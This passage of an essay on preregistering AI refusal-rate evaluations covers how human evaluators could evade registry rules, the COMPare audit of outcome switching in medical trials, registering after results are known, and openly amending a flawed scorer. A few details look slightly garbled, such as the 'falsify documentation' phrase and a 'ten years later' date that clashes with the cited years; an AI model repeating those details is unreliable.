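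Researchers surveyed in the cohort study mostly gave practical reasons for not publishing their work, such as lack of time or a change of job. Null results and rejection by journals came next. Readers should therefore not assume that a set is overdue because its result was bad. The abandonment form should also be short enough for someone who has already left the project to fill in.

### What false identities still allow

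A determined evaluator can get around all five rules by registering the ten sets under ten names, such as those of friends, freelancers or small companies. The evaluator then opens the set with the favorable result on time and lets the other nine go overdue under names that nobody connects with it.

Identity checks make this kind of cheating harder. A registry that accepts any email address gives almost no protection. If it asks for a company number or an official document, the cheat has to recruit real people, any of whom might reveal the scheme. But checking documents costs money, and it would deter some honest evaluators who have reason to stay anonymous, such as a developer's own employees.

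An evaluator's history is useful because a false name usually has none. An evaluator that has registered twelve probe sets and opened all twelve provides better evidence than an organisation that first appeared last week and has opened only one. This is unfair to honest newcomers, but they could ask an established group to run the test for them.

An evaluator can also avoid the rules by using several registries, or by getting bare timestamps from an authority that does not count requests. Readers who want protection against selective opening need a receipt from a registry that enforces these rules. No registry can list a private trial that the evaluator never registered. The ten sets become visible only because Brightwater needed a date for each.

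### Switched outcomes in medical trials

In medicine, registration is common but checking is rare. According to *ERC-8412*, the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors made registration a condition of publication on 1 July 2005. Ten years later, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019), in *COMPare*, tested whether five leading journals were publishing the outcomes that researchers had registered. All five had endorsed CONSORT, reporting guidelines that require a trial report to cover every outcome named in advance and to declare and explain any change.

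The team checked all 67 trials that the five journals published between 19 October and 30 November 2015. For each trial, they compared the outcomes in the published report with those in a protocol dated before the trial began or, if they found none, in the last registry entry from before that date. One researcher extracted the data, a second checked it, and a senior colleague repeated the extraction. If the report declared a change, the team counted the outcome as correctly reported. They sent the journal a correction letter about every trial with undeclared discrepancies.

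| Journal | Trials | Main outcomes correctly reported | Letters sent | Letters published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Annals of Internal Medicine* | 5 | 4 of 9 (44%) | 5 | 5 |
| *BMJ* | 3 | 1 of 4 (25%) | 2 | 2, as online comments |
| *JAMA* | 13 | 18 of 22 (82%) | 11 | 0 |
| *The Lancet* | 24 | 24 of 34 (71%) | 20 | 16 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 22 | 27 of 28 (96%) | 20 | 0 |
| All five | 67 | 74 of 97 (76%) | 58 | 23 |

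The percentages for *Annals* and the *BMJ* come from too few trials to show much about those journals. Across all the journals, researchers correctly reported only 55% of the 818 secondary outcomes they had named in advance, and added 365 new ones without declaring them. That is why the *New England Journal* still received letters about 20 of its 22 trials, despite an almost perfect record on main outcomes.

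Some editors did not accept the standard their journals had endorsed. The *New England Journal* told the team it used its own judgement about which outcomes to report, and *Annals* suggested that switching outcomes was acceptable if it did not affect the main results. *The Lancet* published most of the letters the team sent it, but took 150 days on average.

Goldacre and colleagues counted discrepancies and did not judge motives, so their 58 letters do not show how many discrepancies were attempts to deceive. An earlier review that they cite is more suggestive. According to eight studies, the switch favoured statistically significant results in half the trials with switched outcomes. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often could not see all the outcomes researchers had measured.

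Evaluators can expect the same neglect unless someone is assigned to check results. Checking each trial took the COMPare team between one and seven hours, and checking a refusal test may take about as long if the checker has to request files. A registry should let checkers attach their findings to the registration. Otherwise, whoever published the result decides whether a correction appears.

### Registering after the results are known

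The COMPare team could detect switching because it could compare the reported outcomes with the registered ones. It is much harder to catch someone who gets the result first and then registers a plan to match it. Yamada calls this *PARKing*, for "pre-registering after the results are known". A researcher completes the experiment, perhaps after several attempts, then registers it, waits a little and publishes. The evaluator in the earlier example, who tried 300 prompts on Monday and registered 100 of them on Tuesday, did the same thing.

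Yamada also considers why a researcher would register a study after finishing it, when making up the data is easier. Fabrication is plainly misconduct and carries a heavy penalty, whereas turning the introduction and methods of a finished manuscript into a "plan" takes little work and carries little risk. In 2018, he saw no way for journals to detect this. *Campbell's Law Explains the Replication Crisis* predicts that the practice will spread wherever journals reward registered studies with badges, because registration then becomes a goal in itself. It also predicts that outright fraud will be less common than milder versions that researchers come to regard as acceptable. This argument from incentives seems plausible, but nobody can count the cases that go undetected.

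Late registrations can be counted when researchers don't try to hide them. *Assessing Open Science practices in physical activity behaviour change intervention evaluations* examined 100 published reports and found 77 accessible registrations. Researchers had filed 43 of them before data collection and 34 after it had begun. A reader who took the word "preregistered" to mean that registration came before data collection would therefore have been wrong in 44% of these cases. Only five of the 77 registrations included an analysis plan, so most did nothing to stop the researchers from choosing their analysis later.

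Such weaknesses may be one reason why registration doesn't always change results. Van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues (2023) compared 193 preregistered psychology studies with 193 related ones that were not preregistered in *Preregistration in practice*. They expected fewer positive results and smaller effects among the preregistered studies but found neither. Stricter systems, such as registered reports, in which journals review a plan before the study begins, may do better. In *Study preregistration*, Wiseman and Watt (2026) describe earlier research on a similar system in parapsychology, where studies reviewed this way produced fewer significant results than ordinary articles. Neither comparison assigned studies to registration at random, so researchers who chose to register may have differed in other ways.

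### Amending a registration after a real mistake

An evaluator who finds a fault in a registered plan should correct it openly. Suppose the registered scorer counts every response that mentions a doctor as a refusal. It would mislabel a response that fully answers a question about ibuprofen and then advises the user to see a doctor if the pain lasts. The registered scorer counts 61 refusals in 500 responses (12.2%), while a corrected scorer, applied to all 500, counts 43 (8.6%).

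To change the scorer, the evaluator leaves the original record in place and files an amendment with its own receipt. The amendment contains the hash of the original, the new scorer and the reason for the change. It also states whether the team had by then seen no responses, some of them, or the final rate. The report then gives both rates, 12.2% and 8.6%.

The weight the corrected rate deserves depends on that statement. If the receipt for the amendment predates the earliest possible time of the run, the corrected scorer can replace the old one. If responses already existed but the team says it had not read them, readers have to take its word. Here the team had seen the rate, so the claim of a rate below 10% fails the registered test. The corrected rate of 8.6% is a reason to test again with the corrected scorer and new probes. Leaving out the correction would be wrong, since 8.6% is probably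 nearer the truth, but an evaluator who got 8.6% at first might never have checked the scorer for mistakes.

The new scorer must also go over all 500 responses, because rereading only the 61 marked as refusals could remove false refusals but would not find any refusals the first scoring missed.

Goldacre and colleagues followed similar rules in their own study. They added two outcomes at the end, labelled them as additions and explained why. When others pointed out two coding errors among their 756 listed discrepancies, they acknowledged both. In his Manifund funding appeal, PRML's author, Cüneyt Öztürk, overstated what a New York law requires. He then corrected the sentence, dated the correction and quoted the original wording beneath it. He also left his registry's flagship record visible after stricter rules had demoted it.

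A registry can help checkers by making entries impossible to overwrite and linking each original entry to its amendments. Several amendments don't by themselves indicate bad faith. A checker should worry more about a long, complicated test whose report matches the plan in every detail, because someone may have written the plan after running the test.

### When a signed plan is enough

This process takes time, and some evaluators may not need it. The assurance firm raised this objection when it told Öztürk that its plans already fix the criteria. He concedes on Manifund that fewer people may need PRML than he assumes, even if it fills a real gap.

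The firm is right if the only people who need convincing hold a copy of the plan and would be harmed if it changed. Suppose a hospital buys a chatbot and wants a low refusal rate on ordinary health questions, while the vendor wants to be paid. Both sign a plan with the probes, the scorer and the pass mark. If the vendor later swaps the probes, the hospital can produce its own copy and a court can decide between them, so a hash would add little. The falsify documentation also offers a paid service built around a plan that both sides sign before testing.

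A trusted auditor can stand in for the second party. If a regulator appoints a laboratory, pays it and has access to its files, the laboratory's dated records may be all the regulator needs.

A contract is weaker evidence when both signatories want the same result. If a developer pays an auditor to measure refusals and both hope to announce a low rate, they could agree on a new plan after the run and backdate it. Neither would complain, and outsiders would have no copy of the original plan to compare it with. Public rankings of several companies' models have a similar problem, because nobody has signed a contract with all the readers.

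Outside readers often can't find the rule for judging a result, let alone proof of when it was set. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Sandbox, a government programme for testing AI products, asks participants in writing to publish the thresholds they use to judge their results. Öztürk read all 29 case studies from its 2025 and 2026 rounds and found a rule separating good results from bad in only three. Just one gave an explicit number. He has an interest in finding such gaps, though he has published his reading of each document for others to dispute. The participants may all have had signed plans, but proof of a plan's date would not have helped the public much if the plan itself was unpublished.

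The assurance firm could keep its contract and also prepare for a wider audience by sending the hash of the signed plan to a timestamp authority on the day of signing. If the client later decides to publish the result, it can also publish the plan and the timestamp receipt.
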